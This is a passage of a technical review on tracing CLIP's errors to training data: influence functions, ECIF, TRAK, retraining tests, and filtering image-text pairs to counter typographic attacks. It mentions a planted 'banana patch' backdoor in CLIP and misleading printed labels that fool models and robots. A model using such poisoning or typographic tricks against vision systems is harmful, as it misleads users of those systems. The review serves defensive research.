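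$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta)$$

This is easy to check when the model is a single number. Suppose the data are ten numbers with a mean of 5, and each one's loss is half its squared distance from the model. The mean then minimises the total loss, whose Hessian is 10. If we delete a 14, the formula predicts that the mean will change by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The real change is −1, from 5 to 4.

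Neural networks are a harder case because the derivation assumes a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, and networks rarely train for long enough to reach one, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. The usual adjustments that make $H$ invertible also change what the formula estimates. CLIP's training pairs come from the web and are very noisy. Noise makes the estimates less reliable, according to Ye, Wu and colleagues in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. They trace the problem to the last step of the calculation, from the change in the weights to the change in the loss on new examples. Where that loss curves sharply, its slope is a poor guide to how much it will change.

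### A pair in other pairs' denominators

The derivation also requires each example to have its own term in the loss. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) explains that contrastive losses don't meet this requirement, because a single term depends on several examples at once.

In a batch of three pairs, for instance, CLIP's loss contains six fractions. Deleting the third pair removes the two fractions in which it is the right match and changes the denominators of the other four. Multiplying only the pair's own loss by $1+\epsilon$ accounts for the two fractions that disappear but not the four that change.

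Each of those changes is usually tiny, but they add up. For any image, the probabilities of the wrong captions sum to 1 minus the probability of the right one. So the loss pushes wrong matches apart with the same total force as it pulls right matches together, and an average pair has as much effect as a negative example as it does as a positive one.

The effect of deleting a pair depends on how much it differs from the pair that replaces it. When researchers retrain CLIP on a smaller dataset with the same batch size, another pair takes the deleted pair's place in the batch and also acts as a negative. If the deleted pair was an ordinary negative, its replacement will have much the same effect. Scores that leave out the negative role should therefore be least accurate for unusual pairs, such as a pair whose llama caption often appears in the same batch as photographs of camels.

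### ECIF's positive and negative parts

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, extends the influence function to CLIP's loss. The extension is called ECIF (Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss).

The positive part is the classical calculation applied to $\text{Pos}_n$, the sum of the two terms in which pair $n$ is the right match. The negative part needs a way to remove the pair gradually from everyone else's denominators. ECIF adds $\log\zeta$ to all the similarities in the pair's row and column of the grid, which multiplies their exponentials by $\zeta$. For another image $k$, the loss then becomes

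$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{kk}}}{\sum_{j\neq n}e^{S_{kj}}+\zeta e^{S_{kn}}}$$

where $S$ is the similarity after multiplication by the logit scale. At $\zeta=1$ this is the original loss, and at $\zeta=0$ caption $n$ has vanished from it. Expanding around $\zeta=1$ and keeping only the first-order term gives a change of $(\zeta-1)\,p_{kn}$, where

$$p_{kn}=\frac{e^{S_{kn}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}}$$

is the probability the model gives to the wrong caption $n$ for image $k$. Write $q_{kn}$ for the probability it gives to the wrong image $n$ for caption $k$. The negative part and the estimated change in the weights after deletion are then

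$$\text{Neg}_n=\sum_{k\neq n}(p_{kn}+q_{kn}),\qquad \Delta\theta\approx H^{-1}\left(\nabla\text{Pos}_n+\nabla\text{Neg}_n\right)$$

The expansion is most accurate for negatives with low probability, which contribute little to the loss. Removing caption $n$ changes image $k$'s loss by $\log(1-p_{kn})$, which the expansion estimates as $-p_{kn}$. For a probability of 0.01, the actual change is −0.01005, very close to the estimated −0.01. For a probability of 0.73, the actual change is −1.31, but the estimate is only −0.73. The approximation is therefore poor for wrong captions with high probability, which are the ones most likely to be involved in an error.

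*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* also prints the formula with each of these fractions upside down. A wrong match with a probability of 0.5 would then count as 2, and one with a probability of 0.0001 as 10,000. The gradient would also point the opposite way. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed formula, the negative part mostly reflected matches to which the model already gave very low probabilities.

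To find harmful data, ECIF estimates how deleting a pair would change the loss on a clean validation set. For tracing the cause of a single misprediction it uses a constrained score, because a pair can appear influential simply by moving the weights a long way in directions that have little to do with the error. The constraint sets a limit on how far the weights may move, and the score measures how much the pair can change the loss on the misclassified image within that limit. If we consider just one of the two parts, with $v_n$ for the change it makes to the weights, this amounts to ranking pairs by

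$$\frac{\left|\nabla L_{\text{test}}^\top v_n\right|}{\lVert v_n\rVert}$$

Suppose deleting pair A would move the weights by 10 units and change the loss on the misclassified image by 0.5, while deleting pair B would move them by 1 unit and change the loss by 0.2. Under the constraint, pair B ranks higher because it changes the loss by 0.2 per unit of weight movement, compared with 0.05 for A. This ranking is useful for finding training pairs specifically related to the mistake. It's less suitable for choosing what to delete, since deletion doesn't limit how far the weights move and removing A would change the loss more. The absolute value also hides whether a pair made the mistake more or less likely.

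### What the ECIF experiments tested

All of these experiments fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on small labelled datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The scores therefore cover only the aircraft and food pairs used for fine-tuning, not the web pairs used for pretraining.

The most relevant test retrains the model without the 10% of training data that ECIF rates as most harmful. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The figures for both kinds of deletion come from the January 2025 preprint, and those for the full data come from an online summary of the final version.

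| Dataset | Full data | After random deletion | After deleting "harmful" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 22.18 | 23.07 | 23.50 |
| Food101 | 83.85 | 84.93 | 84.83 |
| Flowers102 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.31 | 73.50 | 72.83 |

Deleting the supposedly harmful data did slightly better than random deletion on aircraft and slightly worse on the other three. This comparison with random deletion shows no sign of a repair.

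The text of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* nevertheless reports a gain of about 1% on Food101, probably because it compares the result with fine-tuning on the full data. Against that baseline, accuracy rose by 0.98 points when the harmful data were deleted and by 1.08 points when random data were deleted. Perhaps fine-tuning on less data kept the model closer to its pretrained state, which would help no matter which examples were removed.

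The paper's defence is a chart of Food101 accuracy after deletions of different sizes. The chart also appears in the ICLR slides for *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, where it covers deletions of up to 90% of the data. According to the online summary, random deletion steadily lowers accuracy in that chart, while deleting harmful data raises it at first. ECIF may well have an advantage over random deletion when much more than 10% of the data is deleted, but the table doesn't support one at 10%.

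In another comparison, each method identified the most harmful 10% of Food101, and the resulting accuracy was 84.90% with ECIF, 77.27% with TRAK and 78.35% with TracIn. The comparison lists retraining separately, at 84.83%, so the other figures are probably from models whose weights the researchers adjusted with each method's formula. If so, the comparison shows that ECIF's formula is a better substitute for retraining, but it provides little evidence about which examples each method would delete.

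ECIF seems to be a reasonable substitute for retraining. After random deletion on Food101, the adjusted model reached 84.87% accuracy and the retrained one 84.93%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.00% and 73.50%. But two models with the same overall accuracy can still make different mistakes, and a good estimate of the effect of removing a large random group doesn't imply a good ranking of the individual pairs in it.

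ECIF's best evidence that its scores pick out particular harmful pairs comes from a test in which the researchers shuffled 10–30% of the labels. Eight of the ten examples scored as most harmful came from the shuffled part, compared with the one to three expected by chance. But ten examples are very few, and mismatched captions are easy to detect, since CLIP's own similarity between image and caption would catch many of them.

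For natural mispredictions, the evidence is visual. The constrained score picked out training images that resembled the misclassified image in shape or texture, and the preprint shows some of them side by side. This appears unchanged in the final version. The slides include no test of deleting the traced images and retraining, and the summary describes the tracing results as visual only. The MS COCO experiment showed that resemblance is weak evidence of a cause.

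### Comparing scores with retrained models

Park and colleagues proposed a stricter test for attribution scores, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. A researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, often containing half of it, and trains a model on each. For a target $z$, the scores predict that the output of the model trained on $S_j$ will rise and fall with

$$g(z,S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)$$

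The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the outputs $f(z;\theta(S_j))$ of the retrained models:

$$\text{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\;\{g(z,S_j)\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the difference between the "camel" and "horse" similarities is −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.01 in four retrained models. If the scores predict that order except with the top two models swapped, the LDS is 0.8.

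Park and colleagues reported the LDS for TRAK on image and text classifiers, but not for their CLIP experiment. The slides for *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* list accuracy after removal and running time as the measures for ECIF, so they don't provide an LDS for CLIP either.

A high LDS would still leave some doubt about whether deleting pairs will repair an error, because LDS doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Scores ten times too large give the same ranking and therefore the same LDS, but anyone who wants to correct a label needs to know whether a deletion will shift the similarities by 0.03 or by 0.003.

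Random subsets also differ greatly from a targeted deletion. A random half of the data would contain about 115 of the 230 pairs that taught CLIP to see bananas in a small patch, and almost always between 90 and 140. The patch might work in every model trained on such a half. The scores would then have almost no difference between models to predict, even though deleting all 230 pairs removes the effect completely.

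### Duplicates and group effects

Deleting pairs one at a time can be misleading about the effect of a group of pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of the leave-one-out effect, which influence functions are meant to estimate.

Near-duplicates are the clearest case. Suppose only two almost identical pairs teach CLIP some link, and a single number $w$ measures its strength. Each pair adds a loss of $\tfrac12(1-w)^2$, which is lowest when the link has a strength of 1, and a small penalty of $0.05w^2$ draws $w$ back towards zero. With $k$ copies of the pair, the total loss is lowest at

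$$w=\frac{k}{k+0.1}$$

This gives a strength of 0.952 with both pairs, 0.909 with one and 0 with neither. Deleting either pair lowers the strength by 0.043, so each looks harmless to remove. Deleting both lowers it by 0.952, or 22 times as much. The influence function also underestimates the effect of deleting both, because it estimates a fall of 0.023 for each pair and therefore 0.045 for both.

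The gap widens quickly with the number of copies. With 798 copies, the number of birthday-cake captions in CC3M, the influence estimates sum to about 0.0001, yet deleting every copy would reduce the strength from almost 1 to 0. The estimates are so small because the model has learned these examples almost perfectly, so their gradients are close to zero. TRAK's factor of $1-p$ makes its scores small for the same reason.

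A real CLIP model has far more than one weight, and the cake pairs might still have larger scores than unrelated pairs. But the example shows that a pair with a small score can belong to a harmful group. ECIF has the same problem because it estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members.

Scores from models trained on random halves of the data, as in *Datamodels*, can account for two duplicates. About a quarter of the halves contain neither, and a regression on the results would give each pair a score of 0.476, which adds up to the full 0.952. But a typical half would still contain about 399 of 798 copies, so that method would miss the larger group too. It might be better to group near-duplicates first and retrain without the whole cluster.

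Adding influence estimates can also give the wrong total when there are no duplicates. With the ten numbers from before, deleting two 14s lowers the mean by 2.25, but their influence estimates add up to 1.8. In that example, deleting a tenth of the data has an effect 11% larger than the estimate, and deleting half has twice the estimated effect. D3M removed a fifth of its training data on CelebA-Age and still repaired the classifier, so scores with such errors can be useful. Its success depended on getting the sign right for most examples, not on predicting the exact effect of the deletion.

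### Scores that measure different things

Two methods can disagree about which pairs matter even if both are perfectly accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that every score depends on three choices: which output to explain, how to change the training example, and what training follows the change. They varied one choice at a time in a simple classifier for pictures of clothes. The classifier's loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the effects accurately instead of estimating them roughly.

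All three choices affected the ranking. Replacing the usual loss with the gap between the right class and its strongest rival changed which examples ranked highest. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. The largest disagreement was between taking one small training step and finding a new minimum, whose effects were almost uncorrelated.

That last result suggests another reading of the MS COCO experiment, in which deleting the pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. TracIn adds up the effects of single training steps, while TRAK is designed to approximate the solution that retraining would reach. TracIn may have measured that sum well, but the sum may be a poor guide to what deletion does.

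For a repair, an attribution score should estimate how deleting a pair and retraining from scratch would change how much better the image matches the right description than the wrong one. None of the methods so far fully does this. TRAK's CLIP experiment used a different output, ECIF's constrained score limits how far the model's weights can move, and metagradient selection estimates the effect of slightly increasing a pair's weight in training instead of deleting the pair.

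The choice of output is the easiest to fix, because comparing two descriptions takes almost no extra computation. In tests on wrong labels and on language models, Li and colleagues found that using an output close to the behaviour of interest could identify relevant training examples that the usual loss missed.

### Errors that build up during training

Some attribution methods avoid assuming that the model has reached a minimum by following the training run. They record what the model did at each step and estimate how leaving an example out of one step would have affected the rest of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by leaving examples out and rerunning the remaining steps.

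Much of the error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models, including the original CLIP, are trained with AdamW or something close to it. AdamW adjusts the size of each weight's step according to earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues derived scores that account for AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects for some of their models, all trained with AdamW.

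| Model and data | Learning rate | Scores assuming gradient descent | Scores following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

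Following the right optimiser improved the scores every time, but the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, mattered just as much. At the highest rate, even the better scores for the small image network were almost useless. The estimates assume that each step has a linear effect. That assumption is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps.

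This is discouraging for CLIP, which normally starts from random weights and trains for a long time. An estimate of a pair's early effect has to hold after thousands of later steps. A short fine-tuning run with small steps, starting from a pretrained model, is much easier to analyse, so good results there may not carry over to pretraining. The test also made a smaller change than real deletion would, because it left an example out of a single step and kept everything else the same. Deleting a pair removes it every time it would have appeared and alters the batches around it.

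### Do the highest scores go to relevant examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in cases where they knew which data had taught a language model something. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain grammatical feature. They then found the test cases that only the first model got right, and checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as the source. They did the same for facts about the world, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

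On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact in question. How relevant they were, and in what way, varied with the setting. One ranking scored each example by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence and its influence on an almost identical incorrect one. This is the language-model equivalent of comparing "camel" with "horse".

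The earlier research they review was less encouraging about facts. In language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, keyword search found texts stating a fact more reliably than an influence method did. The influence scores may still be right, because a text can help a model answer a question without stating the answer, as Park and colleagues' experiment with mT5 suggested.

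The banana patch that Huang and colleagues planted would suit this kind of test on CLIP. A researcher could compute TRAK or ECIF scores for a photograph carrying the patch and count how many of the 230 planted pairs ranked at the top. Because these pairs are alike, the test would also show how much group effects matter in practice.

### Attribution with and without the image

For a model that uses both pictures and text, the ranking can depend heavily on whether the image is included. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen and Gemma that generate text about images. They ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on an answer, then removed the image and ranked them again. In the most extreme case, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.797, so examples near the top with the image tended to be near the bottom without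 it.

They also split each example's influence among features inside the model, such as one that responds to a certain kind of object. The ranking of those features was much more stable, with a correlation of up to 0.795. Removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers on one visual question-answering task, compared with 8.3% when the researchers removed the most active features instead. This is good evidence that the features mattered to the answers, but verifying the ranking of training examples would require deleting examples and retraining the model. Unlike CLIP, these models also learn to write text rather than to match images with captions.

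The same idea could make attribution more specific in CLIP. If CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod because it has a label reading "iPod" stuck to it, a researcher could score the training pairs for that photograph, then cover the label and score them again. Pairs that score highly only when the label is visible are more likely to have caused the error than pairs that score highly both times, which may just contain apples or music players.

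## A direct test: removing pairs with text in the image

An "iPod" label on an apple can make CLIP respond to the label and ignore the fruit, because reading is often the easiest way to match a training image with its caption. Suppose a training batch includes a photograph of a book cover whose caption gives the book's title. The cover art may fit hundreds of the other 32,767 captions, but the printed title probably fits only one. CLIP's loss rewards a match made by reading just as much as one made by recognising the object. Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone adds a misleading label on purpose.

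Researchers can test removal directly on this error because they can automatically find the pairs whose images contain text and delete them all without computing attribution scores. Three papers from 2023 describe models retrained on data filtered this way.

### Captions that repeat the printed words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs from the web used to train several OpenCLIP models. They found text in 54.6% of the images. A third of the pairs had captions with at least one word that also appeared in the image, which they call parrot captions. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the matching image, or 30% when the comparison allowed for the software's spelling mistakes.

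Lin and colleagues tested how much OpenAI's trained ViT-B/32 model relies on text in images by painting over the text and measuring the similarity between image and caption again. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336. Painting over only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered this to 0.299. Painting over areas that matched the outlines of text in other images lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the picture explains very little of the drop to 0.299.

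LAION-2B excludes pairs whose similarity was below 0.28 according to an OpenAI CLIP model, so a difference of 0.037 can decide whether a pair is included. A pair that would score 0.25 on its picture alone could pass with the help of printed words. A CLIP model that recognises printed words therefore selects data that train the next model to recognise them too. In CC12M, a web collection filtered with rules instead of a CLIP model, only 6% of caption words appeared in the images. The two collections differ in other ways, but this is what we would expect if the CLIP filter favoured parrot captions.

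### Retraining with and without text

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on parts of LAION-2B. They selected pairs by three criteria:

1. Whether the image contains any text.
2. The share of the caption's words that also appear in the image. If $W_c$ is the set of words in the caption and $W_i$ the set of words in the image, this share is $|W_c\cap W_i|\,/\,|W_c|$. A bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine" scores 0.5.
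3. How far the similarity between image and caption falls when the text disappears from the image. This picks out the pairs that a CLIP model matches mainly by reading.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the first two criteria, with training sets of 3 million and 12 million pairs and two image encoders. All training sets within a column are the same size.

| Training pairs | ResNet-50, 3M | ViT-B, 3M | ResNet-50, 12M | ViT-B, 12M |
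|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% | 16.2% | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Text in every image, but no words shared with the caption | 19.3% | 13.2% | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Text in every image, with at least 30% of caption words shared | 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.9% |

Removing the images with text improved accuracy in every column of the results table. With 12 million pairs and a ViT-B encoder, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.4% to 37.0%, and the average over DataComp's 38 tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.364. Training only on images with text cut ImageNet accuracy to 12.9%.

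The models in the fourth row were trained only on images that contain text, yet they did about as well as those trained on random pairs. If text in an image were harmful in itself, they should have done about as badly as the models in the third row. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from captions that repeat the text. When the words in an image don't help the model match it to its caption, the model has to use the rest of the picture.

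Random pairs are a generous comparison, though, because more than half of them also contain text. The models in the fourth row did worse than those trained without text, but closed about three-quarters of the gap between the third row and the second. Some of the remaining gap may come from repeated words that the software misspelled and so failed to match. Posters and advertisements may also be less useful than ordinary photographs for learning ImageNet's classes. Captions that repeat a larger share of the text tend to be shorter, which may partly explain why the models in the last row did so badly.

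The third criterion exposed a weakness of the CLIP-score filter, which favors pairs with high similarity. Among sets of 3 million pairs, those that depended more on text had higher average similarities but produced worse models. A ResNet-50 trained on the set that depended least on text, which had an average similarity of 0.319, reached an ImageNet accuracy of 18.1%. Training on the set that depended most on text, which had an average similarity of 0.376, gave an accuracy of only 0.9%.

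### Do the retrained models read less?

A model can gain ImageNet accuracy and still read text in images. Lin and colleagues measured reading by printing single words on blank images and averaging the similarity between each image and its word. Their clearest comparison used 3 million pairs from CC12M. A ResNet-50 model scored 0.186 when trained on random pairs, 0.121 when trained on pairs without text in the image, and 0.220 when trained only on pairs with text. The corresponding scores for a ViT-B model were 0.127, 0.096 and 0.148. Neither model lost ImageNet accuracy when trained without the text, so the lower scores did not come from learning less overall.

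Lin and colleagues also trained a model on a much larger filtered set of 107 million LAION pairs and compared it with existing models.

| Model | Training pairs | Text-matching score | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered LAION | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% | 0.443 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% | 0.525 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% | 0.565 |
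| DataComp medium, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% | 0.258 |
| DataComp large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% | 0.437 |

The filtered model's text-matching score was less than half of OpenCLIP's, but it was trained on about a twentieth of the data. After removing images with text, Lin and colleagues also required a similarity above 0.3 and a minimum score for visual appeal, and they removed near-duplicates. We therefore can't tell whether the average fell from 0.565 to 0.443 because the model lost the images with text or because it lost so many others, and we can't attribute the whole fall in the text-matching score to the missing text. The unfiltered medium DataComp model had a similar number of pairs and recognised far fewer objects, yet it scored 0.268 on text matching, so a small dataset alone doesn't seem to explain the filtered model's 0.163. Training a model with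 the same recipe on 107 million random LAION pairs would be a much better test.

Reading is also a useful ability, and a model that loses it does worse on some tasks. Lin and colleagues measured this with BLIP, a model that can match images with text, write captions and answer questions about images. They pretrained each version on 3 million pairs and fine-tuned it for each task. The table shows how often each version ranked the right image first for a caption. TextCaps has captions that require reading text in the image, and MS COCO has captions of everyday scenes.

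| Pretraining pairs | TextCaps | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.34% | 48.91% |
| No text in the image | 31.83% | 49.96% |
| Text in every image, but no words shared with the caption | 38.05% | 49.55% |
| Text in every image | 70.10% | 42.89% |

Removing images with text from BLIP's training data lowered its TextCaps score by 24.5 points and raised its MS COCO score by one point. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, fell less, from 15.36% to 13.65%. In the third row, BLIP learned little about reading from images whose text the caption didn't repeat, which supports the earlier conclusion about captions. The pairs behind the shortcut seem to be the same ones that teach BLIP to read, so deleting them is unlikely to remove the shortcut without also harming reading.

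### Keeping pictures that also show their subject

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) argue that deleting every image with text discards useful pictures. They sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand. In 21%, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19%, both the text and the rest of the image matched it. A photograph of a wine bottle can teach a model what a wine bottle looks like even if the caption repeats the label.

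T-MARS is designed to keep such photographs. It detects the text in an image, fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and uses a CLIP model to compare the altered image with the caption. In the LAION experiments, it removes the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity. Training then uses the original images from the remaining pairs, with their text intact. T-MARS detects text without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation that reading would.

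In the hand-sorted sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs that matched only through text and kept 46 of the 96 that matched through both text and visual content. An older filter, which removes any pair whose image text shares five characters in a row with its caption, kept only 21 of those 96. But T-MARS also removed 76 of 234 ordinary pictures without text because their similarity to their captions was low.

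On 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 model reached 32.5% on ImageNet with T-MARS, compared with 29.1% with the older filter and 26.3% with no filter. Part of T-MARS's lead over the older filter may come from text that the older filter missed. The older filter would have kept about 65% of the hand-sorted sample, but it kept 86% of the pairs in the training experiments. Maini and colleagues also found that the software often failed to read web images correctly.

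The same experiments help explain why the CLIP-score filter does well on DataComp even though the LAION pairs it scores highest are so poor. On DataComp's medium pool, the filter raised ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points. On LAION, keeping the top half of the pairs by CLIP score lowered it slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%. DataComp's pool contains many obvious mismatches, which the filter removes. LAION's pairs had already passed a CLIP filter, so there were fewer mismatches left for a second pass to remove, and it was more likely to select for images with text.

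To check which pairs are harmful, Maini and colleagues added different types of pair to a set of 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added, averaged over three seeds. Pictures that matched their captions raised accuracy by 0.23 if they contained no text and by 0.27 if they contained matching text. Pairs that matched only through text lowered it by 0.89, about as much as images paired with the wrong caption, which lowered it by 0.80. However, the text-only pairs were made artificially by printing a title on an unrelated picture, whereas a real book cover at least shows what a book looks like.

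T-MARS is a good way to improve recognition, but Maini and colleagues did not test it against misleading labels. It may not repair the error, because about 22% of the pairs it kept in the hand-sorted sample still had text that matched the caption, down from 40%. A model trained on them would still have many examples from which to learn to read.

### Adding misleading words to ImageNet

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to the strict definition of repair. Working at Apple, they used 1.1 billion pairs from public and internal collections. A text detector found text in about 40% of the images. They compared models trained on four sets: all the pairs, a random 0.7 billion, the 0.7 billion without text in the image, and all the pairs with the text in the images blurred. Each model had a ViT-B/16 encoder and trained for 340,000 steps of about 32,000 pairs,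 so models trained on the smaller sets got as much training as the others.

For the test, Cao and colleagues printed a word on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The word named a wrong class that CLIP was likely to confuse with the right one, such as "goose" on a picture of a duck. They used OpenAI's model to choose these classes, which avoided fitting the test to their own models' mistakes.

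| Training data | Ordinary ImageNet | With a misleading word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.93 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% | 32.46 |
| 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 22.56 |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.77% | 68.78% | 1.99 |

The error rate on the altered images was 31.2% after removing the images with text, compared with 64.3% after removing as many pairs at random, a repair of 33 points. A general improvement can't explain this repair, because accuracy on the ordinary images rose by only 2.6 points. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, removing the images with text raised accuracy from 40.94% to 74.55% on the altered images and from 75.13% to 76.29% on the ordinary ones.

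Cao and colleagues report only one model for each combination of encoder and training set, so averaging over several seeds would make the test stricter. But the effect is far larger than the usual differences between runs, and it appeared with both encoders. Their result is the strongest evidence so far that removing pairs can repair a natural error in CLIP at a realistic scale.

Blurring the text helped much less than removing the images, possibly because the detector sometimes found only part of the text in an image. Blurring would then have left the rest of the text readable, while removal would have deleted the whole image. Blurring also keeps captions whose content is no longer visible, so the model trains on more mismatched pairs.

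Cao and colleagues accept that their filtered model may have lost the ability to read text in images, and propose leaving that task to separate software. They did not measure the loss, but the BLIP results suggest it could be large.

### A better filter can increase misreading

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose correctly 99.1% of the time with the writing covered, but only 40.1% of the time with it visible. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding the same words digitally had a similar or somewhat stronger effect, so the digital text in the ImageNet test is probably a reasonable substitute for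 real labels.

Westerhoff and colleagues included several models from DataComp's large scale, which differ only in how Gadre and colleagues filtered the data. The table also lists the ImageNet results that Gadre and colleagues reported.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Correct with a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 45.9% | 88.7% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| High CLIP score and ImageNet-like content | 63.1% | 80.1% |

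The CLIP-score filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 12 points but more than doubled the error rate on images with misleading notes, from 11.3% to 28.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the weakness of the OpenAI model that computes the scores. Better models may also read text better, but general ability is not the whole explanation, because the model in the last row was the best on ImageNet and was misled less often than the one trained on the highest CLIP scores.

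Of the models trained on the first two sets, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy misread more often. Choosing between the sets by that accuracy would have favored the model with the worse shortcut.

The text-matching score is an imperfect measure of misreading. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 model scored higher than OpenAI's on blank images with printed words, but it chose correctly more often on photographs with sticky notes, 74.7% of the time compared with 60.8%. A photograph contains an object as well as the word, and a model that reads well may also recognise the object well enough to choose correctly despite the note.

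None of the filters that Westerhoff and colleagues compared removes images because they contain text. A search for follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated the *Less is More* test on photographs of this kind. Recent defences instead change how a finished model works. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the components that respond to text and suppresses them during use, without further training, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) takes the same approach. The problem still has practical consequences, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies how printed stickers can mislead household robots that rely on CLIP.

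### Why deleting a type of pair worked

The cause of misreading appears to be spread across many training pairs. Cao and colleagues removed about 400 million pairs, as many as in OpenAI's entire original dataset. They selected the pairs by type, using a text detector rather than attribution scores. The experiment contradicts the view that an error with so many sources can't be repaired.

It does not establish that such a large deletion was necessary. The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that deleting only the pairs with parrot captions might have most of the same effect. If CLIP learned to read "iPod" only from pairs that show that word, deleting just those pairs might be enough for that word. But Lin and colleagues found that CLIP matched less common words slightly better than common ones, which is hard to explain if it learns each word separately. It may instead learn groups of letters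 that many words share. This evidence is weak, because less common words also tend to be longer and CLIP did better on longer words. Retraining CLIP without any pair that shows "iPod" would directly test whether it can still learn to read the word.

Deleting pairs is also easier to do for text than for most shortcuts, because images with text cover many subjects, and deleting them leaves most subjects with plenty of other pictures. In the earlier camel example, balancing the backgrounds meant deleting 90% of all the camel pairs. So the success with text is good evidence that deleting a type of pair can work, but weaker evidence that it would work for camels on sand.

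The scale of the experiment also mattered. In the sticky-note test, models trained at DataComp's medium scale were right about 90% of the time whether or not the writing was visible. They could not read well enough for the notes to mislead them, so there would have been almost no misreading to repair in an experiment at that scale.

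## Whether a fix found at small scale holds at full scale

DataComp's medium-scale models read text too poorly to show much misreading, but researchers often have to work at that scale or below. For example, Park and colleagues' test of TRAK on MS COCO took 1,000 training runs. A single run at DataComp's largest scale takes about 41,000 GPU hours, so 1,000 runs would take about 41 million GPU hours.

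The usual workaround is a proxy model, which is smaller than the full model or trains on less data. Someone choosing between filters needs only the ranking to carry over from the proxy, so that the filter that produces the best proxy also produces the best full-scale model. Someone using attribution needs the scores of individual pairs to carry over, so that pairs that harm the proxy's predictions also harm the full model's. For a targeted repair, the reduction in one particular error has to carry over. Most of the evidence on CLIP concerns rankings, and a ranking can stay the same at every scale while the effect on a particular error changes.

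### Ranking filters at different scales

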